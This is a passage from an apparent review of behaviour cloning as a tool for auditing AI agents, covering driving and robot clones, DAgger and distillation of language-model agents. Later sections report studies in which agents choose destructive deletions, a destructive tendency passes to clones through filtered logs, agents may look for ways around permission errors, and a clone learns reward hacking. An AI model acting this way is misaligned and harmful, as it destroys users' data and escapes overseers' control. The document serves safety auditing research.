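The collision counts varied widely between trials, but every measure of driving favoured the clone that predicted the logs less well.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a version of this problem in CARLA, a driving simulator, without adding any misleading input. The driving program they cloned knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. A stationary car in the logs usually stays stationary at the next moment, for example at a red light. The clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

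This "inertia problem" got worse with more data, with a larger share of episodes failing because the car stood still as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. On most tests, the clones trained on 10 hours did best. The researchers reason that additional hours mostly repeat common situations and add few rare ones. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it.

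Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, measured clones' habit of repeating their previous actions. They cloned agents that controlled six simulated bodies, such as a walking figure and a hopping leg. The clones saw current and previous joint positions, from which they could infer the last action. The researchers trained a small network to predict the next action of each clone and each original from its previous nine actions alone. In every task, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the original's. Some clones of the agent that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, never started to move.

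In Hopper, the plain clone had about a tenth of the held-out error of a clone trained to avoid copying the previous action, but it earned less than half the reward. To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues added a second network, trained to recover the previous action from the clone's internal summary of its observations. Training penalises the clone when the second network succeeds, unless the same information helps to predict the next action. Their full method also limits how much information the summary can hold.

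The figures below, calculated from their results, compare clones with originals on five of the tasks. Repetition is the error in predicting a clone's next action from its earlier ones, divided by the same error for the original. A value of 1 means the two are equally predictable, and a lower value means the clone is more repetitive.

| Task | Repetition, plain clone | Repetition, full method | Share of original's reward, plain clone | Share of original's reward, full method |
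|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.12 | 0.26 | 16% | 61% |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 0.19 | 11% | 14% |
| Walker2d | 0.19 | 1.24 | 24% | 53% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.30 | 0.55 | 61% | 94% |
| Reacher | 0.22 | 2.05 | Rewards are negative | Rewards are negative |

The improved HalfCheetah clone earned nearly as much reward as the original but was still much more repetitive. In Reacher, the same method made the clone less predictable than the original. A method that improves a clone's performance can therefore still leave its behavior more repetitive or less predictable than the original's.

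An auditor can run this check without the original agent, using only the logs and some rollouts of the clone. If a cloned software agent repeats its last command in 30% of steps and the original did so in 5%, the auditor should not trust the clone's long rollouts.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues call the problem causal confusion, because the clone treats something that accompanies an action as its cause. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is simply covariate shift, made worse because the clone's own actions affect its later inputs. The dispute is partly about names, because De Haan and colleagues also hold that a false cue does no harm while the clone encounters the same mix of states as in training.

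De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find the false cue and remove it. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then look for the right subset, either by running the variants and comparing rewards or by querying the original agent about states where the variants choose different actions. In MountainCar and Hopper this identified the true causes, and running the variants took only tens of episodes. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach a similar reward.

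Spencer and colleagues would correct for the difference in states instead, and some results favour that approach. In Wen and colleagues' Walker2d test, DAgger, which removes no inputs, earned 89% of the original agent's reward after 1,000 queries but 29% after 100. The method that discourages copying earned 53%. Removing a cue seems to take fewer queries if one knows which cue is false. DAgger doesn't require that knowledge, but it needs the original agent to answer its queries.

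Removing a cue can be a mistake for an auditor, because a language-model agent reads its previous action, and that action may influence the next one. If the file-deleting agent tends to delete a second file because it has just deleted a first, a clone that can't use its previous action will lack that habit. Choosing among variants of the clone by reward can also lose the original's behaviour, because it favours the variant that performs best even if the original performs badly.

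Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a more cautious way to remove inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the original. They demonstrated it on two simple control systems. The method requires setting the state in which a system starts, and an auditor working from finished logs can't do that.

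### How well held-out error predicts driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues studied whether clones that predict steering more accurately also drive better. They trained 45 networks that differed in their data, architecture and training methods. At 11 points during each network's training, they compared its steering error on held-out data with the share of 25 trips it completed in the CARLA simulator.

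The table shows how strongly error correlates with completed trips, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The results are for an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather. For each error measure, they include only the half of the networks with the lowest error.

| Held-out test | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with noise added to the original's driving | 0.54 |
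| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of errors that are large relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |
| Share of wrong choices between left, straight and right | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that differences in squared error account for only about 15% of the variation in completed trips. The side cameras helped because they showed the road as it would look if the car were pointing the wrong way. Adding noise had a similar effect because it pushed the original off course, so the data included its recoveries. Both methods gave the test examples of states that a clone might reach by mistake.

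An auditor with finished logs can't add noise to the original agent, but the logs may contain accidents that serve the same purpose. If the network sometimes failed or a file was missing through no fault of the agent, the auditor can measure the clone's accuracy in those episodes separately. That accuracy is probably a better guide to the clone's behaviour in rollouts than its accuracy over all steps, although nobody appears to have tested this on software agents.

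Average error can also hide the most important mistakes. Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving networks with similar average error. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error that lasts a few moments hardly changes an average over hours of driving. An auditor should therefore measure the clone's error at risky steps, such as those just before a deletion, separately from its error at other steps.

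These tests measured whether a clone drives well. Developers who test self-driving cars in simulated traffic need simulated drivers that behave like real ones, including making the same mistakes. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, gives each entry about a second of recorded traffic and asks for 32 possible eight-second continuations, in which the simulated road users respond to one another throughout. The challenge compares these with the recorded continuation on measures such as speed, distance to other vehicles, collisions and leaving the road, and scores each entry by how probable its simulations make the recorded one.

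An auditor who compares a clone's event rates with those in the logs could likewise start the clone partway through logged episodes and run it many times from each point. This would catch a clone that gets stuck like Mario, but the auditor would learn little about very rare violations.

### Detecting when a clone has left its logs

Even a clone that passes such tests may wander into unfamiliar states during a particular rollout. One way to notice is to train several clones on the same logs, each from a different random start. They should agree where the logs are informative and may differ elsewhere. For K clones, a common measure of disagreement in state s is

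D(s) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₐ πₖ(a | s) ln [πₖ(a | s) / π̄(a | s)]

where π̄ is the average of the clones' action probabilities. De Haan and colleagues used a measure of this form to decide which states to ask the original about.

Suppose two clones must choose between deleting a file and waiting. If one gives deletion a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, D is 0.37. If both give it 50%, D is zero, even though each clone is uncertain. D can therefore, in principle, distinguish states where the clones have learned that the original agent acts at random from states where they have learned too little.

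The auditor has to choose how much disagreement triggers an alarm, and can use held-out logs to do so. Setting this threshold per episode is better than setting it per step, because false alarms add up over an episode, as errors do.

Clones trained from different random starts can have very different faults. Codevilla and colleagues compared two driving clones trained in their 2019 experiments on the same data with the same settings. One used more throttle and often ran into the car in front, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. An auditor who trained only one of them might call the original reckless or timid, depending on the clone. An auditor who trained both would see that at least one of these faults came from the clone's training.

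But clones can also agree and all be wrong. The Tux Kart clone used a type of linear regression that has exactly one best solution for a given set of data, so retraining it from another random start would produce the same controller with the same errors. Larger networks can share faults too, if the logs lead them all to learn the same shortcut. Comparing clones that receive different inputs may reveal more of these faults. A clone that can't see its previous action has to rely on the traffic light, so it would disagree with one that just repeats its previous action.

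The main alternative is a density estimate. The auditor fits a model of how common different states are in the logs and raises an alarm when the clone reaches a rare one. This might have caught Mario standing against an obstacle, but it would probably miss the inertia problem, because a stationary car is one of the most common states in the driving logs and the clone fails by staying stationary too long.

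For a language-model agent, whose state is its whole history, a density estimate may raise too many false alarms. A different date or file name can make a history look unusual without changing what the agent does. Comparing summaries of the history would help, but someone would then have to decide which details affect the agent's actions.

Neither method shows what the original agent would have done. If the auditor tests the clone with a full disk, a situation that never appears in the logs, a good alarm should go off at the first step, but the auditor learns only that the clone is guessing.

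### Robotics and the August 2026 study

Many recent robots are trained to copy human operators. They predict a series of actions from the last one or two camera images and carry out part of it, sometimes up to a second's worth, before checking the camera again. This is called open-loop execution, and it often works better than checking after every action. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound, and Zhang and colleagues' theory of action chunking supports this for stable systems.

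*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) reported evidence that another cause often matters more. A human operator remembers things that a clone can't see in its two images, such as how long they have been pausing or which way they meant to go round an object. A clone that looks again after every action has to guess the plan each time, and may keep changing it. If it carries out several actions before looking again, it sticks to one plan for longer.

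To test this, the researchers wrote two programs that controlled a simulated robot arm as it attached a leg to a table. One program chose each action using only the current and previous moments, which the clone could also see. The other behaved more like a person, following a hidden plan, waiting up to 16 steps before moving to the next stage, and repeating its alignment movements a hidden number of times.

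Clones of the simpler program did best when they made a new observation after every action. Clones of the program with hidden plans and clones of a human operator did best when they carried out several actions between observations. In three other simulated tasks, the researchers compared human demonstrations with ones that depended only on what the clone could see, and found the same difference.

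Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding errors directly in the table task. With 100 demonstrations, even clones of the simpler program did best when they carried out four actions before looking again, which suggests that compounding errors mattered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best choice only slightly towards looking more often. They also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections from states in which the clone had begun to fail. This shifted the best choice slightly for clones of the simpler program, but not noticeably for clones of the program with hidden plans.

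So compounding errors matter but do not fully explain why open-loop execution helps. The direct comparison covers one task, and 120 corrections is fairly few for DAgger. Zhang and colleagues had found that longer open-loop execution helped even when the demonstrator used only information the clone could see. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a small training set or the removal of failed episodes could explain the difference. The demonstrator succeeded about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes could make the remaining actions depend on more than the current state. An auditor who removes failed episodes from an agent's logs could cause the same problem.

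The failures in the table task look like Mario's but have a different cause. The robot hovered over the table leg and repeated its alignment movements without ever picking the leg up. The demonstrator had made each of these movements, in states that the logs covered, but the clone could not track how many times it had already tried. A density alarm would be unlikely to go off, and DAgger's corrections didn't fix these failures because they came from a demonstrator that still used information the clone lacked. Pomerleau had seen a related fault when ALVINN reached a fork in the road and its steering swung between the two branches.

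Giving the clone a longer memory worked better. Among clones trained on 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden plans, those that saw the last 12 to 20 images and looked again after fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best clone with two images carried out six actions before looking again and succeeded 90.6% of the time. The difference was larger when a real robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. The best setting with two images succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 90% for eight images and more frequent looking. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the uncertainty is wide, but a second real task, sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, showed the same pattern.

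History can give a clone information that the original used, but it can also supply a shortcut, as in the driving experiments, where a clone that saw the car's history drove worse. The balance depends on the task, the amount of data and the design of the network. Zeng and colleagues used separate encoders for recent and older images, and sometimes hid the recent encoder's output during training so that the clone would learn to use the older images. Success on both real tasks still fell when they increased the memory from eight images to 12.

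A clone of a language-model agent can usually read the whole logged history, so it should be able to count its own attempts. It would still lack any plan that the original made in reasoning the log omits. Suppose the file-deleting agent decides, without logging the decision, to clear one directory before starting on another. A clone trained only on its commands may switch between the two and leave both half empty, and the auditor might conclude that the original tends to leave tasks unfinished.

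## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers clone a language-model agent by taking an existing model and continuing its training on the agent's logs, which is called fine-tuning. Unlike ALVINN's network, the clone therefore starts with knowledge and behaviors from earlier training. Researchers usually want a smaller, cheaper agent, so they mostly report how many tasks the clone completes. Only a few of their measurements show how closely it matches the original.

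### From logs to training text

The researchers write out each episode as one long text containing the task, the agent's first command, the computer's reply, the next command and so on. The clone reads all of it, but the loss counts only the tokens that the original wrote. For a command a made up of tokens y₁ to y_m, following a history h, the loss is

−ln π_θ(a | h) = −Σ ln p_θ(y_j | h, y₁, …, y_{j−1})

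The clone is trained on histories and partial commands written by the original, but in a rollout it continues from its own, so errors can build up within a command and across commands. If the clone matched the original's next token 99.9% of the time, it would reproduce a 100-token command exactly about 90% of the time, and all 50 such commands in an episode less than 1% of the time. Most of the mismatches would be harmless, such as a different name for a temporary file, but one wrong token in a path can make a command delete files in the wrong directory.

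Many agents also write down their reasoning before each action, and a clone does much better if the log includes it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* cloned a web-browsing agent built on GPT-5.5, which completed 70.9% of the test tasks, using three small open models. The researchers kept only its successful episodes. The clones completed these shares of the tasks:

| Base model | Before training | Cloned from actions only | Cloned from actions, reasoning and notes |
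|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.0% | 9.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.6% | 12.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |

The gap is large partly because this agent sees only the current web page and its own earlier responses at each step, so it has to write down anything it will need later. A clone trained on actions alone never learns to take these notes. An auditor whose logs contain only commands may have the same problem.

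The best clone in the table fails about 70% of tasks, while the original agent, GPT-5.5, fails about 29%. An auditor watching the clone would therefore see more failures caused by cloning than failures the original would have had.

The original's writing style is also a problem. The small models assign its reasoning a much lower probability than their own text, so training mostly teaches them wording. To address this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 correct the clone's failed episodes in the clone's own style, and they added a penalty that keeps the clone's reasoning close to its earlier habits. This raised the smallest Qwen clone to 41.1%, but the method no longer copies how the original reasons. The same clone also almost stopped scrolling. The researchers compared its actions with its own earlier ones and not with GPT-5.5's, so the comparison doesn't show whether it became more faithful.

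### DAgger for software agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to agents that fix bugs. The original was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the clones started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The clones trained on 2,338 tasks from real software projects, each with tests that check the fix.

As in earlier uses of DAgger, the original agent takes some of the turns early in training and fewer later. This keeps a weak early clone from spending whole episodes in hopeless situations.

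The researchers then tested the clones on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from public projects, of which 466 ran on their machines:

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Plain cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger procedure improves on plain cloning by 4.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger. Some of this gain may be unrelated to unfamiliar states, because the plain clones learned only from the original's successful episodes, while the DAgger procedure also keeps the original's answers from failed ones.

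Li and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly, which is rare. They let the 4-billion-parameter clones work on 100 tasks and compared clone and original at every token, in the situations the clones had reached. Their measure, the reverse KL divergence, is

Σ π_clone(x) ln [π_clone(x) / π_original(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. For the plain clone it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose again to about 0.126. For the DAgger clone it stayed near 0.10. So further training on the original's own episodes eventually made the plain clone less like the original in the states that the clone itself reached.

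Even the better clone is not very close to the original by this measure of fidelity. The divergences add up over a sequence of tokens. At 0.10 per token, a 100-token command has a total divergence of 10, so a typical command from the clone is about 20,000 times as probable under the clone as under the original. Much of that difference may be harmless variation in wording, which the measure can't distinguish from a difference in conduct.

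Reverse KL is also a poor way to detect misconduct that the clone fails to reproduce. Suppose that at one token the original begins a deletion 2% of the time and the clone 0.01% of the time. The reverse KL is only about 0.02. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.09, because it then weights each token by how often the original chooses it. Either value would be too small to notice in an average over thousands of tokens, so an auditor would have to examine the risky steps separately. Both versions also require the original's probabilities, which the provider of a closed model usually doesn't release.

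The clones' faults changed with training too. The smaller model submitted a fix in 52% of tasks before training and 98% after plain cloning. But among the submitted fixes that failed, the share that failed mainly because of broken syntax or a crash rose from 6.6% to 20.3%, according to a language model that Li and colleagues used as a judge. Their breakdown doesn't cover the original agent. An auditor who saw only a clone's broken code could easily mistake it for a weakness of the deployed agent.

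### Errors in the history and errors within an action

DAgger corrects for drift in the clone's history, but a clone can also drift halfway through writing a command. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) studied the two kinds of drift separately in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*. In their training examples, either the original or the clone could produce the history, and either could write the beginning of the current action. In every case, the clone learned the original's probabilities for the next token.

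These are the success rates for clones based on Qwen3-14B:

| History from | Start of action from | Questions with tools | Office work | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 84.9% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| Clone | Original | 85.2% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Original | Clone | 84.3% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Clone | Clone | 79.1% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

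The method in the first row is the closest to cloning from logs, although a log records only the token the original chose, not the probabilities the original assigned. The method in the second row is like DAgger. Their results differ by less than four points in every column, which suggests that training on the clone's own histories makes little difference.

Gao and colleagues found that 82.7–85.0% of the clones' histories contained an earlier mistake that the agent had not yet corrected, compared with 14.0–19.1% of the original's. Training a clone only on the original's histories therefore gives it few examples of how to deal with a mistake.

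The researchers then restarted all four Qwen3-14B clones from the same 300 histories, 100 from each of three benchmarks, in which the untrained model had already made an error. The clone from the second row corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. The clone from the first row had beaten the one from the last row by 4 to 8 points when both started fresh on these benchmarks. From the faulty histories, it completed about as few tasks as the last-row clone, which showed a weakness in recovering from errors that had not been visible in the fresh-start results.

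The original agent in this study was the same model as the untrained clone, but it also received written guidance that the clones did not, with strategies, tips on using the tools and common mistakes. Without that guidance, the models completed only 7% to 42% of tasks. The gap between 83% and 14% therefore reflects both the clone's drift and the original's advantage, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often the clone of a deployed agent would drift. The clones also had to reproduce actions without seeing what caused them, as happens when a log omits the system prompt. However, the test was unusually favourable in that clone and original had the same starting weights, which an auditor of a closed commercial model can't arrange.

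Errors within an action also affected the original. Gao and colleagues took histories that contained an uncorrected mistake and had the original finish an action that the clone had begun. Another language model judged whether the result was appropriate. With Qwen3-14B, 83.8% of actions were judged appropriate when the original wrote the whole action, 76.0% when it continued from the clone's reasoning, and 60.2% when the clone had also written half of the command. So an auditor who puts the original in a state that the clone reached should do so at the end of a turn and let the original write its own reasoning and command. Otherwise, the original may complete a half-written deletion that it would not have started.

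The training method also affected how often the clones repeated failed actions. Across three base models, clones trained on the original's histories repeated a failed action in 14–20% of the test episodes the researchers examined, compared with 7–9% for the DAgger-like clones.

### A few more steps from the original

An auditor with brief access to the original agent could have it take over from the clone for a few steps, which shows how the original gets out of situations missing from the logs. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares this with collecting additional complete episodes. The researchers trained a clone on complete episodes, let it run, stopped it at a random step, and had the original continue. They then trained a new clone on both the old and new data.

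The benefit was largest on command-line tasks. Training on three steps from the original agent at each stopping point raised the success rate by 7.7 percentage points over the first clone. The new clone was 5.4 points better than the best clone trained on complete episodes alone, and its data cost 83% less. The test had only 70 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 5.4-point difference is wide, from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On search-based questions, training on two steps gave half a point more than the best alternative. On household tasks, the clone had an advantage only when the original continued to the end, and that advantage of 1.1 points could be due to chance.

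The researchers also tried discarding the continuations in which the original failed, which made no clear difference to accuracy on the two benchmarks where they tested it. Discarding them would do more harm in an audit, because the clone should copy the original's failures too. The researchers also found that dropping the last steps of long continuations sometimes helped, and they suspect that those steps often come from an original that is struggling. This is also risky for an audit, because an agent may start deleting files when it is struggling.

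### Stopping too early or carrying on too long

Long episodes take a lot of compute to train on, so developers often cut them off after a fixed number of tokens. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found that the cut-off changes how the clone behaves. They trained Qwen3-8B four times on about 59,000 episodes of command-line work by DeepSeek-V3.2, varying only whether they kept roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each episode.

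The clone with the shortest cut-off tended to stop before it had finished. Its training data showed how DeepSeek starts a task but much less of how it recovers from a failed command or checks its work. Over eight attempts at each test task, this clone succeeded 78 times in total, compared with 111 for the clone with a 12,000-token cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 16,000 tokens gave no further gain (110 successes), but the average successful run lengthened from 10.8 turns to 12.7. The researchers interpret this as over-persistence, meaning that the clone continues when it no longer needs to.

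All four clones were made from DeepSeek, so at most one of these levels of persistence can be DeepSeek's. An auditor would have to compare the clones with DeepSeek on the same tasks to find out which, if any. This matters because persistence can be a safety problem. If the file-deleting agent meets a permission error, it will leave the files alone if it tends to give up early, but it may look for a way around the restriction if it is very persistent. A clone could show either tendency just because of where the auditor cut the logs.

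An auditor can check for this by training clones with two or three different cut-offs. If a trait appears with only some of the cut-offs, it probably comes from the clones' training. Comparing the lengths of the clone's episodes with those in the logs also helps.

Dang, Just and Jia got better results by training a clone on 8,000 tokens first and then adding only the long continuations to which it assigned the highest probability. Keeping the most probable three quarters raised the successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. This selection is a bad idea for an audit because it favours behaviour that the clone already rates as probable and is likely to discard a continuation that contains a rare deletion.

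### What the base model fills in

When a clone meets a situation that the logs don't cover, its behavior depends heavily on the base model, which already had ways of handling problems such as full disks and suspicious files before cloning.

For *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which an agent could reasonably either destroy something or choose a reversible action, such as archiving a file. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of trials, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 16.2%. If training on an auditor's logs did not change the models' behavior in such situations, a clone built on Qwen would choose a destructive action first about 13 times as often as one built on Llama, whatever the original agent does.

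The available tools had an even larger effect. When the untrained Llama model had only one reversible alternative, it chose the destructive action in 77.2% of trials, compared with 1.2% when it had the full list of tools. An auditor should therefore give the clone the same tools the original had.

Cloning can also create a destructive habit that neither model had. As a control, the researchers trained one original to choose reversible actions and cloned it. In a test where the clone planned only one turn, its first action was destructive in 6.9% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. For a clone of an original trained on unrelated harmless tasks, the rate was 16.4%. These originals wrote short plans with a single action, and the researchers think the clones learned to act immediately instead of investigating first. When the clones could investigate over several turns, the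 difference from the untrained model fell to less than two percentage points.

Before blaming the original agent for a clone's misconduct, an auditor should run the same test on the untrained base model and, if possible, on a clone of a harmless agent made in the same way. If all three models have the same deletion rate, that rate is not evidence about the original agent.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking logs

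A clone can sometimes pick up a trait from logs that never show it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that made this effect known in 2025. Researchers told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named the cat more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when both models had the same base.

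Dang, Xie and Younis tested whether a tendency to delete things can pass to a clone in this way. They trained an original on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer, then recorded 400 episodes of it working on 60 harmless tasks, such as listing files or writing reports. A filter removed every episode that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. The clones learned from what was left, and the researchers tested them on the 100 ambiguous tasks. They trained three clones for each pair of models:

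| Original and clone | Destructive choice before training | Average of three clones | Each clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, cloned with Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B, cloned with Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 8B, cloned with Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |

The effect persisted when the clones could act over several turns and see the results. With Llama 8B as both original and clone, the clone irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for the clone of the original that preferred reversible actions. The effect was weaker when the clone came from a different model family, and one of the three Qwen clones deleted less than it had before training. Tang and Yen also found some transfer between different base models in *Imprinting*, so a shared base isn't strictly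 necessary.

Nobody knows how the tendency gets through the filter. The filter may be partly responsible. It removed between 39% and 84% of this original's episodes and almost none of the harmless originals', so the clones may have learned something from which tasks were missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in larger models, where the filter removed much less.

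This effect is too unreliable to use as a test, though it could help an auditor by revealing a tendency that the original never acted on in the logs. An auditor who trained only one Llama 3B clone could have got a rate of 28% or zero. In another check, removing a single episode from the training data changed one clone's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

Nief and colleagues studied the original number experiments with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the model's weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A model trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when tested without one. Dang, Xie and Younis used LoRA for all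 their clones, so the deletion tendency might not pass to a clone trained in full. Testing a clone under a new system prompt might also suppress a trait that it inherited, and the auditor would then miss it.

### How much of a safety trait survives

In a few experiments, Dang, Xie and Younis measured the same habit in the original agent and its clone. One experiment used chmod, a command that changes who can read or alter a file. They trained the original to use chmod first whenever a task involved permissions, although other commands would have worked as well. In a test of only 20 tasks, the original always used chmod first. Its clone, trained on logs without any chmod commands, did so in 30% of the tasks, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

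In a more realistic set of command-line tasks, the original agent was trained to give everyone full access to a file. In tasks where it changed permissions, this was its first change 51% of the time. The clone did the same in 2 of 26 tasks, and the untrained model never did. The clone's rate would therefore have been far too low as an estimate of the original's. An auditor with unfiltered logs would probably get a closer copy, since this behaviour had been removed from the logs used here.

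The researchers trained another original to destroy things mainly when a trigger phrase was present, but its clones did not inherit this conditional behavior. This may be because the original had learned the rule only weakly, but the result agrees with earlier studies in which a student model did not learn simple triggers it had never seen.

Most clones obeyed explicit prohibitions. When the instructions forbade destruction, the clones destroyed something in 0–3% of trials in all but one configuration, where the rate was 14.1%. The untrained models may already have obeyed such prohibitions, so it isn't clear that the clones learned this from the original agent.

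Refusals and concealment may be especially hard to copy. Given the results of *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, a clone might comply with a request that the original would refuse. The students trained by Prasanna and colleagues revealed their quirks more readily than the originals did. This difference could help an auditor looking for a hidden tendency but would mislead one who wants to know how the deployed agent responds.

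Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, can arise from the copying itself. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a method in which the clone writes its own answers and is scored by the probabilities the original assigns to them. This worked well with one pair of models, but in another pair the original assigned higher probabilities to overlong, repetitive answers, and the clone learned to produce those instead of reasoning as the original did. An auditor who judged that clone by the original's probabilities would have given it a good score.

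## Studies that used a clone to learn about the original

Only a few researchers have used a copy of a system to draw conclusions about the original, and they could check only some of those conclusions. The best-checked studies involve systems that score one case at a time. Such a system's output doesn't affect its next input, so errors can't compound.

### Copying risk scores

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, audited four risk-scoring systems with a method that needs no queries. It works from records that list each person's details, the score the system gave, and what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. The researchers trained one model, the mimic, to reproduce the scores. They trained a second model of the same type to predict the real outcomes. Both models were additive, meaning that each input makes its own contribution to the prediction:

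prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

The method can also include terms for pairs of inputs. Because the contributions are separate, the researchers could subtract one model's contributions from the other's. For example, if being 18 adds less to the mimic's prediction than to the other model's prediction of the outcome, the original may underestimate the risk that 18-year-olds pose.

The first test of the method used a score with a known formula, which estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The formula gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded features, the mimic recovered these three weights and gave every other feature zero. This was an easy test because the formula was additive, like the mimic, and the records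 contained all of its inputs.

The second check used a real system, the Chicago police's estimate of how likely a person is to be involved in a shooting. The released data had 16 features, but the police said the score used only eight. The mimic was given all 16, and the other eight, which included race and sex, had no importance in it. They did have importance in the outcome model, so they contained information that the police's system could have used. The mimic's result matches what the police said, although the researchers had no access to the system itself.

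They had no such check for COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The mimic's typical error was 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a more flexible type of model did no better. Compared with the real outcomes, the mimic overestimated the risk for African Americans and women and underestimated it for white people. Tan and colleagues offer possible explanations, including too few records for some groups, a simpler formula inside COMPAS, and inputs missing from the records. They say they can't tell which is right without further tests.

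They devised a test for missing inputs. If the records lack something that affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic's training data only reduced its error from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of records was probably not the main problem.

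The test can't detect a missing input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome. An auditor looking for unfair treatment would particularly want to find such an input.

### Matching scores for the wrong reasons

A copy can match every score and still weight the inputs differently from the original. If two inputs always have the same value in the records, the formulas 3x₁, 3x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ all give the same scores. The problem remains when inputs are only partly correlated, as real ones usually are. If COMPAS used an unrecorded input that is correlated with race, part of that input's effect would show up in the mimic as an effect of race.

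Tan and colleagues include race in the mimic even when the original may not use it. A system that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups differently through inputs such as income or education, and the mimic may reveal this. If race contributes to the mimic's predictions, that is evidence of a pattern in the original's scores, but it doesn't show that the original takes race as an input.

A high average match can also hide important differences. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained simple surrogates to reproduce neural networks' predictions. Some matched the networks closely but lost the networks' accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained on it directly. An auditor doesn't need a clone to predict real data accurately, but the result shows that the small part a surrogate gets wrong may be what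 made the original distinctive.

### Traffic controllers as decision trees

In a sequential task, the auditor also has to consider what happens when the copy acts on its own. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) cloned two programs that drove simulated vehicles around a track with junctions. They recorded 11 vehicles on each of five tracks and trained decision trees on 125,000 examples. Each tree selects one of five accelerations through a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as speed or distance to the next junction.

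The researchers had written both programs by hand. One was itself a decision tree that used six features, so an exact copy was possible, but the cloned trees had to find those six among 308 candidates. The other included a type of feedback control that no finite tree can reproduce exactly, and its clones' accuracy on held-out actions levelled off at about 97.5%.

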